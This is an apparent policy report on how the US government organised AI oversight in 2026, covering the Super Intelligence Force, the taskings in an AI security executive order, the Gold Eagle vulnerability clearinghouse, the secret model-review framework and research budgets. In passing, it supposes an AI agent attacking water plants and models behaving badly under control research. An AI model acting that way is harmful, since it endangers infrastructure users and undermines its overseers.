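
- Jay Clayton, the chair, is director of national intelligence.
- Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law and is investigating two of the AI companies.
- Emil Michael, a vice chair, is the Defense Department's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor, a vice chair, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring.

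*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the other members include the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks. The task force answers to Trump and Wiles, the chief of staff.

The task force includes nearly everyone who fought over the draft order in May, so any agreement they reach there is less likely to collapse on the morning of a signing ceremony. But the officials named so far come from few of the agencies that do the technical work. None is from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, or from the Energy Department and its laboratories.

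#### The charter, the deadline and the first assignments

The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the 120 days began on Thursday 15 October, when the force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, not with Trump's announcement. The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027.

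*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the three main pieces of work that came out of the first meeting. Clayton and National Cyber Director Cairncross will run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed at the White House in September. Michael will build a system for companies to report incidents to the government. PCAST, the president's outside science advisers, will write a study of AI risk.

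The PCAST study covers cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability", which could cover both how developers keep a model within its instructions and who is responsible when they fail. If the task force wants to use the study in its own report, PCAST has well under four months to write it. Sacks could also help produce the study as a co-chair of PCAST, a post he held in the spring, and then receive it as a member of the task force.

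The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg obtained and Stan relays. In the same week, the force's leaders warned AI companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Without rules to back that warning, the leaders can enforce it only with the powers they hold in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate a company that has misled its customers, and the Defense Department can buy from another company, but Clayton, the chair, has no such power over an AI company.

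#### Criticism and the case in favour

Critics have focused on what the force lacks. Stan (2026) writes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has "no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government". Koskinen's and Reed's councils had no statute either, but both had an executive order that set out agencies' duties to the chair. The lack of a budget matters more if the force will run operations, such as an incident-reporting system that needs analysts on duty at night.

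Another complaint concerns Clayton's expertise. The biography published by ODNI, the office he heads, lists a career in finance and law, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairman of the investment firm Apollo, and chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He is also new to intelligence; his confirmation hearing was in July 2026. The new role extends well beyond intelligence, since Clayton will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

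Klain's record suggests that a coordinator does not need technical training if specialists are close at hand. The choice of agencies therefore matters more than the chair's degree, and the critics have a better case on that point. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles Homeland Security's work with power companies, hospitals and water plants, has no visible part in the task force. Geller (2026) pointed this out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* the day after the announcement. The omission is strange because Trump told the task force to work with the operators of critical infrastructure, and CISA deals with them every day.

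The assignments of 15 October did a little to meet both objections. PCAST can supply outside experts, and Cairncross brings in a White House office that works on cybersecurity, though it is mainly advisory. If an AI agent starts attacking water plants, the plants will need CISA's staff, and the force would do better to involve them beforehand.

Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers, who work on infrastructure security at Auburn University, wrote *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* (2026) before Trump chose anyone. They argued that a new title or organisation achieves little without clear objectives, authorities and accountability, and did not much mind whether he picked a czar, a force or existing agencies. The force has an objective for its first 120 days and a clear line to the president, but its authority is still mostly borrowed.

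There is also a good case for the force. Frances Townsend, George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, sees a chance to strengthen national security and achieve a second large aim at the same time, according to RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026). The intelligence director can see secret reports on foreign AI programmes that a civilian coordinator might struggle to get. The Senate has confirmed Clayton in his main job, and its committees regularly question whoever holds that post, whereas Sacks's White House position required no confirmation. The force also has a direct line to Wiles, and Love and Gebbie never had that kind of access.

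Clayton might let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. His background may help here, because he used to chair the commission that supervises a similar body for stockbrokers. But stockbrokers have to join theirs by law, and the commission can overrule it. An AI version based only on a voluntary accord would have neither feature. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose priorities Daws reports, also wants the task force to work on the security of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on talks with China.

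Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, have since suggested that the force also prepare for other safeguards failing. They doubt that the argument between safety and innovation will ever be settled. By early December, with two months left for the force to finish, outside writers were still discussing what it should do.

Its biggest practical problem may be that its leaders have too little time. Koskinen had only one job, but Clayton also oversees 18 intelligence organisations, and his three vice chairs have agencies or large offices of their own to run. Simon managed two posts in 1973, but he had the backing of a statute and a large staff. Unless Clayton gets a full-time deputy whom the other departments take seriously, the working groups will probably do whatever their own leaders have time for.

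### A permanent council for technology

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had proposed a more durable arrangement in its final report of March 2021. It wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president and run from day to day by a new assistant to the president. The council would write a national technology strategy and oversee how departments carried it out.

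The commission reasoned that the existing offices each cover one side of technology. The NSC covers security, the National Economic Council covers jobs and trade, and OSTP covers science. Selling advanced chips to another country involves all three. The commission wanted a single forum, with a chair senior enough to make cabinet members attend, where officials would weigh those interests before the president decided.

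Neither Biden nor Trump created the council. One objection is that a fourth White House body would have to agree with the other three on who handles what, and nearly every subject now involves some technology. Another is that a council depends on the interest of whoever chairs it. For example, Clinton let the National Space Council, which the vice president also leads, lapse in 1993 although Congress had provided for it by law, and it stayed inactive until Trump revived it in 2017.

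Even so, the proposal deals with a problem that the Super Intelligence Force can't solve as a temporary body, because disputes over chips, model releases and foreign access will go on long after February 2027. The vice president already sits on the force, and so do two of the cabinet members who disagree most often. Trump or a later president would find it easier to turn the force into a standing council with a small permanent staff than to start again. The council would also need the commerce and energy secretaries.

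### Matching the arrangement to the task

A lead agency is the best choice when one department already has most of the powers and specialists, and the work will last for years. Evaluating frontier models is an example, because it needs a laboratory, security clearances and staff who have evaluated earlier models, none of which a coordinator can put together in a few weeks. The president's job is to publicly name the lead agency and tell the others what they must give it.

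A council suits problems, such as chip exports, where departments want different things and will have to accept a compromise. It also helps with following up on a long directive. It works badly when the chair is too junior to interrupt a cabinet secretary, and it is too slow for an emergency.

Emergencies and fixed deadlines call for a coordinator. The job should be narrow enough to describe in one sentence, and the president should treat it as temporary. The coordinator needs access to the president and the cooperation of OMB from the first day, because departments will quickly notice if either is missing.

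A task force is good at working out the answer to a question, such as the one in the Super Intelligence Force's report about what the federal government should be responsible for. It is not suited to receiving incident reports, because companies will have incidents for as long as they build models. The February report should therefore name a permanent agency to take over that work and set a date for the transfer.

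Presidents can also combine these arrangements and give each part a different job, as Clinton did in 1998 for the Y2K computer problem. John Koskinen coordinated the work and chaired a council, each agency led on its own systems, and OMB kept the figures.

A wrong choice usually becomes visible within a few months. Some of the signs have already appeared in AI policy:

- Officials who lose an argument go around the lead to the president and win. After this has happened once or twice, nobody has much reason to argue in front of the lead at all.
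- Two people each believe that the job is theirs, as Bessent and Cairncross seem to have done in spring 2026. They need a written decision.
- Departments stop sending people who can commit them to anything, and meetings end with promises to check with someone else.
- The lead can't say which agency's budget will pay for the next step. A czar in this position needs OMB's help, and a task force should probably hand the work to an agency that has the money.
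- A temporary body keeps taking on permanent duties, and no agency has started hiring people to inherit them.

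## Writing an order that agencies can carry out

Once the president has chosen a lead, someone has to write down what that person must produce and by when. These instructions, called taskings, usually appear in an executive order or a memorandum. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, on the security of advanced AI, has nine taskings. Some are precise, but others contain almost nothing that anyone could check.

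### What a tasking needs

An agency can carry out a tasking, and outsiders can check the result, if it has six parts:

1. One answerable official. The White House needs to know whom to phone on the day after the deadline. If a clause names two people, each can wait for the other.
2. A verb that names a product. If an official has to publish a list, the list either exists on the due date or it doesn't. "Prioritize", "support" and "promote" are much weaker because almost any activity fits them.
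3. A date. Drafters normally count from the day of signing.
4. A legal basis. The official needs a power to do the thing, from a statute or from the president's authority over the executive branch. Citing it in the clause saves agency lawyers from having to find it or argue about it.
5. The people to consult. The lead needs information or help from some other agencies, but every name adds a round of comments.
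6. A way to settle disagreements. The clause should say who decides if a consulted official objects, and how quickly.

Drafters most often leave out the last part. They also use two similar phrases that officials tend to read differently. "In consultation with" usually means that the lead has to ask for another official's views but may ignore them. Many officials take "in coordination with" to mean that the other official has to agree. Executive Order 14409 uses both phrases without defining them.

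### How a draft is cleared

The clearance process is supposed to catch such gaps before the president signs. Under Kennedy's 1962 procedure, an agency that proposes an order sends OMB the draft with a letter explaining its purpose, its effects and how it relates to existing laws. OMB, the other agencies and the Justice Department review the draft, and then the Office of the Federal Register checks it for clerical errors. If OMB or the attorney general disapproves, the draft can still go to the president, but only with a statement of the reasons.

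These readers look for different faults. OMB's budget staff ask what a task will cost and who will pay. The Justice Department's lawyers ask whether the president has the power to give the instruction. The agency that would do the work can best tell whether a 30-day deadline is too short or whether another agency already runs a similar programme.

Agencies also use their comments to protect themselves. A department that dislikes a firm duty may ask to add "as appropriate" or to replace "issue" with "consider", and a White House in a hurry may agree. The drafter has to work out which comments correct a mistake and which would remove the obligation.

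Executive Order 14409 went through little of this. The May draft reportedly skipped the usual review by the departments. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Trump approved the revised version on the evening of Monday 1 June. Aides wrote the final language on Tuesday morning, and he signed it that day. That left at most a few hours to check the last changes.

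### The nine taskings

The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its 30-day and 60-day deadlines fell on 2 July and 1 August.

| Clause | Lead | Task | Others to involve | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritize the cyber defence of systems for intelligence, military and classified work | None | 2 July |
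| 2(b) | Defense Secretary | Prioritize the cyber defence of the department's own systems | None | 2 July |
| 2(c) | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA's director | Release directives and guidance that protect civilian agencies, expand AI-based defences and help hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools | OMB, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | 2 July |
| 2(d) | Treasury Secretary | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | National Cyber Director, National Security Agency (NSA), CISA | 2 July |
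| 2(e) | OMB director | Determine whether existing grants could support AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities | National Cyber Director, CISA | 2 July |
| 2(f) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Expand cybersecurity hiring through the Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme | None | 1 August |
| 3(a) | Treasury, Defense (through NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | Build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Chief of staff, National Cyber Director, science adviser, Commerce and its standards institute | 1 August |
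| 3(b) | The same three | Design a voluntary framework for early government access to covered models | The same officials | 1 August |
| 4 | Attorney general | Prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None | None |

Clause 2(d) is one of the order's better clauses. It has a single lead, a product, a date and a short list of people to consult, and it defines the clearinghouse's purpose. It cites no statute, but it hardly needs one while companies take part by choice. It doesn't cover what happens if CISA or NSA refuses to share information with the Treasury.

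Clauses 2(a) and 2(b) also have a lead and a date, but these are nearly useless because the clauses tell the officials to prioritize cyber defence by "taking appropriate and expeditious action". The Defense Department would have said on 1 June that it was already doing so, and it could have said the same on 2 July without having changed anything.

Clause 2(c) shows how it helps to name a specific product, in this case a Binding Operational Directive. This is a compulsory instruction on securing computer systems, which Homeland Security can give to civilian agencies under a 2014 law. CISA normally publishes these directives, with a list of required actions and dates, so a reporter or a congressional committee can check them. The law does not give CISA the same power over military and intelligence systems, so the order needed separate clauses for them. Those clauses could still have named a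 product. For example, the order could have required the Defense Secretary to give the president a secret list of the department's most exposed systems, with a repair date for each.

Two other clauses fall in between. OMB has to "determine whether" any grant money is available, so it can comply by finding that there is none, and it doesn't have to report its finding to anyone. The Office of Personnel Management has to expand its hiring routes, but the clause doesn't say by how much. The Tech Force had brought in just ten people by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), so a very small expansion would have met the requirement.

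"Prioritize" is easier to defend in section 4, because prosecutors are supposed to decide individual cases on the evidence, and an order that demanded a certain number of convictions would be improper. But the order could have required the attorney general to report how many such cases prosecutors brought.

### Section 3 and its three leads

Section 3 covers frontier models, and its division of responsibility is the order's biggest weakness. Three departments share the lead, two of them acting through an agency director, and they must consult officials including the chief of staff, the science adviser and the Commerce Secretary. The section's opening sentence names ten officials in all, followed by "other agencies, as appropriate". Nobody on the list has the job of settling disputes among the three leads.

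That sentence requires the leads to consult the White House chief of staff "through the National Cyber Director", a phrase that is very hard to interpret. In these documents, "through" normally introduces a subordinate, as when the Defense Secretary acts through the head of NSA, but the National Cyber Director runs a separate office. The wording may be an attempt to include both Wiles and Cairncross after the disputes of that spring, but it leaves unclear whether the three departments must consult one of them or both.

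Professional readers of such documents have disagreed about which agency leads. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, lists the lead agency first for each task. It puts NSA first for the classified test and the Treasury first for the voluntary framework, although the order gives both tasks to the same three departments. Defense One assigns the test to OSTP, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and CISA, among others. Of these three, the order gives a leading role only to CISA's department and requires consultation with the other two. Both readings are reasonable attempts to identify one responsible agency, since the clause doesn't name one.

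The order does clearly assign one decision to one person. The director of NSA determines the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. This shorter list leaves out the Treasury, which is a joint lead, and Commerce, which houses CAISI.

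Even this clause has a gap. Read strictly, it lets the NSA director set the threshold but not decide whether a particular model meets it. Another clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming an official. Most readers have assumed that NSA decides this too. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, told its clients that the NSA director makes the final determination, which is probably what the drafters meant. NSA is a sensible choice because it knows a lot about attacking computers. But the threshold is secret, so a developer who disagrees with a ruling would struggle to challenge it.

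### What changed between May and June

The draft that Trump refused to sign on 21 May soon leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Readers can therefore compare what people said they had won with what changed in the text.

One of industry's complaints about the draft was that it gave the lead to the Treasury, although CISA and the standards institute usually lead on software vulnerabilities. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) asked what the Treasury's "substantive expertise in this area" was. Frazier and Rozenshtein couldn't see a reason for the choice either, and suggested that it reflected Bessent's influence on AI policy. The Treasury kept the lead in the signed order.

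The larger complaint was that the draft let the government have a covered model for up to 90 days. Some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR. WIRED reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend, Sacks joined Monday's meeting by phone, and Trump agreed once he thought enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

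The drafts differ in only two substantive ways. The window went from 90 days to 30, and the leads must now also consult the Commerce Secretary. The May draft had them go directly to the head of the standards institute, who works for the Commerce Secretary. The other changes are stylistic, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government", or correct a misnumbered paragraph. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, concluded that "practically the same document was signed anyway".

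This makes some accounts of the bargaining look exaggerated. Axios reported that Sacks had secured the shorter window, a voluntary framework and a scope limited to advanced models, but only the shorter window was new in June. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the clause that rules out licensing. The May draft, which Trump turned down, already contained that clause word for word, so they may have won it earlier or fought to keep it.

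Under the order, a developer that takes part can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as a bank or a power company that gets early access to fix its systems. News reports generally described this as 30 days before public release, but the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public gets it, so the developer could wait considerably longer than a month. The order also sets no minimum, so a developer could offer the government two days. Because the window depends on a planned release, the clause leaves open what happens with models that a company keeps for its own use.

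#### The clause that rules out licensing

Section 3(c) begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" and then lists mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits for new AI models. An agency therefore cannot use section 3 as its authority to impose these requirements, but the clause does not affect any power the agency has from another source. Defense One took the clause to mean that the order forbids agencies to impose such requirements, but the wording does not go that far.

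Section 3 could not have supplied that authority anyway. The order cites the Constitution and federal law in general but no particular statute, and Just Security, an online law journal, argues that courts would therefore have quickly blocked a licensing scheme. The clause mainly reassured companies, but it also showed agency staff what the president did not want.

The reassurance lasted only until June, when the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reported that OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of US companies at the government's request, and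 called the result an involuntary licensing regime in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress came to much the same conclusion in the title of *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

A company that has watched the government withdraw a competitor's model will not feel free to decline a review. Section 3(c) did not stop the government from using export controls, because those rest on a separate law. To protect the freedom to decline, the drafters could have barred agencies from using their other powers to punish a developer for staying out of the framework. A president might well refuse to sign that, because it could limit the government's ability to act when a model really is dangerous.

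### Gold Eagle

Ten days after the signing, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warned in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that a gap could open between the administration's AI policy and what agencies did. He cited the departure of skilled staff and the chance that Trump would change his mind again. The two most visible assignments did each lead to a product, but it is hard to say how good either one is.

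The clearinghouse is called Gold Eagle. AI tools can now find flaws in software faster than people can fix them, and several companies may scan the same widely used program and report the same flaw. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software then have to read every report. A clearinghouse collects the reports, removes duplicates, checks which flaws are real and tells people which to fix first.

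The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026). This was 12 days after the deadline, but the order only told the Treasury to "form" a clearinghouse by 2 July, and an agreement on paper might count as forming one. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a reporting tool that spots duplicate reports and helps to validate them, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

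The word "form" also covers only the start of the job. At the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Protecting the data is urgent because a list of unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker. If the clause had said "form and operate", the Treasury would at least have been the obvious agency to answer these questions.

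*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts also considered the government's promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle's design supports both judgements. It coordinates repairs but can't order companies to make them, so it won't do much for a hospital that has no staff to install patches. But a small water utility with one technician could benefit from a reliable list of the five flaws that matter this week.

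### The framework nobody outside can read

The voluntary framework was due on Saturday 1 August. The following Monday, a White House official said it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House wouldn't say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but neither they nor Meta had seen the details of the finished version before a briefing on 4 August. Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended the briefing. Forlini couldn't establish whether the document the companies reviewed was final. The White House calls the framework complete, but there is no public text to check that against.

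The order makes the testing process and the threshold secret, but it does not classify the framework. The official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. The order tells officials to "design a voluntary framework" but doesn't require anyone to publish it, so officials could choose whether to do so.

Because of this secrecy, a company that wasn't at the briefing can't tell whether its next model is likely to fall under the rules, or what protection its trade secrets would get. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that allied governments don't know whether they can be trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework secret "baffling". The order doesn't call for CAISI to pause its public reports on the models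 it reviews, but officials told it to do so while agencies carry out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the big companies had read the rules, but the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models it covers.

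It is reasonable for the government to keep its cyber tests secret. If it published them, a developer could train a model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry NSA most. Publishing the rules on confidentiality, deadlines and who can apply for early access would be much less risky, and agencies routinely publish such rules for their contractors.

### Redrafting the framework clause

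Clause 3(b) has a date and a product. It lacks a single lead, a stated legal basis, a way to settle disagreements and a duty to publish. A stronger version could read:

> (b) Within 60 days of the date of this order, the Secretary of Commerce, acting under 15 U.S.C. 278h-1 and through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, shall publish in the Federal Register a voluntary framework for testing AI models before their release.
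>
> (i) The framework shall give a public test for when developers should ask for a review, name the office that receives their requests, set a time limit for its answer, and state how the Government will protect their models and choose trusted partners.
>
> (ii) The Secretary shall send a draft to the Secretary of the Treasury, the Director of NSA, the Director of CISA and the National Cyber Director by day 30. Each shall reply in writing within 10 days. The Secretary may treat silence as agreement.
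>
> (iii) If the Secretary does not accept an objection from one of these officials, the White House Chief of Staff shall settle the matter or put it to the President within 5 days.
>
> (iv) The Director of NSA shall set out the cyber threshold and the testing methods in a classified annex, and decide whether a model meets the threshold.

Commerce leads here because CAISI already tests models and has agreements with the companies. The statute cited is part of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directs the standards institute to develop voluntary standards and guidelines for AI, so it supports only a voluntary framework. NSA keeps the decision that depends on secret information, and paragraph (iv) makes clear who rules on individual models.

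The public test in paragraph (i) follows a suggestion in Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* to keep the detailed tests classified but publish a rough screen based on computing power or capability. Such a screen will sometimes be wrong. For example, a small, efficient model could fall below a computing power limit and still be very good at hacking. Commerce would therefore have to update the screen often, and NSA would need a way to ask about models the screen missed.

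The timetable in paragraphs (ii) and (iii) leaves about two weeks for corrections and printing, which is tight. But an objection would come out by day 40, early enough to deal with it, whereas in May Sacks raised his on the morning of the ceremony.

The security agencies would probably have objected to a Commerce lead, since they had argued all spring that the work belonged with them. Three joint leads may have been necessary to get any order signed, and Wiles and Bessent had already lost one version. If so, the drafters could have kept all three and still easily improved the order by telling the chief of staff to settle disputes and replacing "design" with "publish".

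## Finding the money and the staff

Executive Order 14409 came with no new money, only an instruction to OMB to look for some in existing grants. Under most orders, officials must likewise do the new work with money that Congress provided for broader purposes, or wait for the next budget.

### Working without a new appropriation

The standard clause "subject to the availability of appropriations" reflects two legal limits. The Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only under a law that Congress has passed. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending, or promising to spend, more than Congress has given their agency, and those who knowingly violate this rule can go to prison. An agency head who has no money for an assigned task can therefore lawfully leave it undone.

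The White House still has several ways to find money during the year:

- Agencies often receive a large sum for a broad purpose, such as computer science research, and choose the projects themselves. OMB can press them to choose the president's priority.
- An agency can usually move money between programmes within one account, often after notifying the congressional committees that fund it. Moving money between accounts takes a statute that allows it.
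- One agency can pay another for work. Homeland Security could pay an Energy Department laboratory to run a test, for example.
- Agencies can lend each other staff.
- The president can ask Congress for emergency money, as Clinton did for the Year 2000 problem and Obama did for Ebola.

Only the last of these brings in new money or people, while the others take them from work that somebody in the agency will want to defend.

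### The budget year

Money for a new research programme normally takes more than a year to arrive. The cycle starts with a memo in which the directors of OSTP and OMB tell agencies what research the president wants. Earlier administrations usually sent it in August, while agencies were preparing their proposals, according to FABBS's *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025), a notice from a federation of behavioural science societies. The memo for fiscal year 2027 came out on 23 September 2025, rather late to influence those proposals. The next one came out on 21 July 2026, and the cycle for fiscal year 2028 continues from there:

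1. In September 2026, agencies send their requests to OMB.
2. Through the autumn, OMB's staff question the requests. OMB usually sends back its decisions around the end of November, agencies appeal, and the president settles the few disputes that nobody else can.
3. On 1 February 2027, the president's budget is due at Congress.
4. Through the spring and summer, the appropriations committees write 12 spending bills.
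5. On 1 October 2027, the fiscal year begins. Congress is usually late, and the temporary laws that keep agencies open generally don't let them start new programmes.

A laboratory that likes an idea in the July 2026 memo will therefore wait at least 14 months for the money.

The memo is a fairly weak tool. In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026) ask agencies to follow their budget priorities "as appropriate", and to favour the physical sciences and computing within spending totals that OMB has already set. They are stricter about how agencies award grants. Every agency with at least $3 billion a year for research had 90 days to send them an action plan on matters such as longer grants and faster reviews. The plans had to include timelines and list the offices responsible, but Kratsios and Vought explicitly excluded budget requests from them.

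The Super Intelligence Force's report is due on 12 February 2027, 11 days after the budget is due. Any new programme that Clayton recommends in the report will miss the 2028 request unless the budget is late or OMB sets money aside beforehand. A late budget is quite possible, since Trump's request for 2026 did not reach Congress until 2 May 2025.

### What a budget crosscut reveals and hides

A budget crosscut is a table that adds up what every agency spends on one subject. The president's budget lists money by agency and account, so without a crosscut, a reader would have to search each agency's documents to find the total. To make a crosscut, officials agree on a definition of the subject, and each agency reports how much of its spending fits. The crosscut doesn't create a shared account, and nobody can use it to move money between agencies.

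Nanotechnology, the control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, has had a crosscut for 25 years. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 764.9 | 761.7 | 459.0 |
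| Energy Department | 469.9 | 448.2 | 368.0 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 453.0 | 403.9 | 131.1 |
| Defense Department | 374.2 | 360.7 | 394.2 |
| NASA | 80.1 | 57.0 | 27.1 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 52.8 | 44.6 | 38.3 |
| All others | 53.4 | 46.3 | 31.4 |
| Total | 2,248.3 | 2,122.4 | 1,449.1 |

Trump's request for 2026 was 36% below what agencies spent in 2024, but the cuts were uneven. NSF would lose 71% of its nanotechnology money, while the Defense Department would gain 5%. The council also sorts the money by purpose. Spending on "responsible development", which includes research on health and environmental hazards, would drop from $53.9 million to $15.5 million, the steepest fall of the five categories. The institute that studies workplace hazards would lose all of its $10.5 million. Cuts of this size are easy to miss in a single agency's budget,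 but the crosscut shows their combined effect on safety research.

The last column of the table is only a request. NASA's figures now include projects in its science directorate that it didn't previously report, so comparing them with older tables could suggest growth that didn't happen.

The running total is even harder to interpret. It was almost $29 billion including the 2020 request, according to JD Supra, and nearly $47 billion including the 2026 request. Ordinary spending of about $2 billion a year accounts for only around two-thirds of that increase. Most of the rest is probably the extra money, about $5 billion, that the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority reported for 2020 to 2022, presumably because some Covid vaccines use fat particles a few dozen nanometres wide. Those vaccines may well fit the definition, but few people would expect a total for nanotechnology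 research to include them.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

The National Nanotechnology Initiative began with officials who had no money of their own. Programme officers at NSF and other agencies started meeting in 1996 to compare their projects, and a formal working group took over in autumn 1998. Its main supporters in the White House were Tom Kalil, then at the National Economic Council, and Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, an article he wrote with Kalil, Lane says they offered to fight for any science agency's request for more nanotechnology money than OMB's guidance allowed.

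Agencies had reason to believe them. Kalil told Karoub (2005), in *Taking some initiative in D.C*, that the OMB director set aside money each year for new initiatives and increases, and that White House offices could propose ways to spend it. The National Economic Council had a large part in the final decisions. In May 1999, in time for agencies' September requests, the White House named nanotechnology as one of 11 research areas to include in them, the American Institute of Physics reported. Kalil also asked researchers for ambitious but realistic goals that a politician could understand, such as detecting tumours before they are visible to the eye.

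Clinton announced the initiative in January 2000 and asked Congress to raise spending from about $270 million to $495 million, an increase that the White House's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) put at 84%. Congress provided $422 million. Agencies were already spending about 64% of that on nanotechnology, so the initiative's first year brought at most $152 million of new money. That was still a big increase for one year. Kalil acknowledged that luck helped, because the government had a budget surplus and a booming technology industry made it easy to win support for research.

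Congress wrote the initiative into law in 2003. Kalil welcomed the stability but pointed out that such a law is "neither necessary nor sufficient to receive one additional dime of funding". A law of this kind authorises spending, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

The number of agencies participating in federal nanotechnology work has grown from eight in the late 1990s to 20 departments, agencies and commissions, although the 2026 budget request included nanotechnology money for only ten. They are supported by the small National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, which says its director and deputy are on loan from other agencies. Coordination cost about $3 million in 2020, or roughly 0.2% of that year's request for nanotechnology research.

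The agencies pay for the office in proportion to the nanotechnology spending they report. The National Academies' *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2016), by an outside panel of experts, pointed out that this gives an agency a reason to leave out borderline projects, since reporting more spending raises its bill. When a president is handing out budget increases, the same agency has a reason to include those projects, so the crosscut can be too low or too high.

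Outside reviewers have generally thought the coordination worthwhile. A second panel, in the National Academies' *A Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2020), found that the office had done its job with "considerable effectiveness" on a small budget, and expected American research to suffer without it. But the panel called the method of coordination "weak". It struggled to find evidence that anyone compared the research with the president's priorities each year and adjusted it, and it thought too few discoveries had become products. Some critics also say agencies have been slow to deal with the technology's risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

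A third review, in 2025, recommended a census of the country's nanotechnology instruments, facilities and staff, which the initiative still needed after 25 years. The shared laboratories and the early jump in funding are the strongest evidence that coordination added something. The $47 billion total is poor evidence of this, because agencies would have spent much of it anyway.

### Research on AI safety, interpretability and security

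Agencies could use the same method for research on making advanced AI safe. This research covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), control (keeping a model within limits even if it behaves badly), and robustness and security (protecting models against attack and theft).

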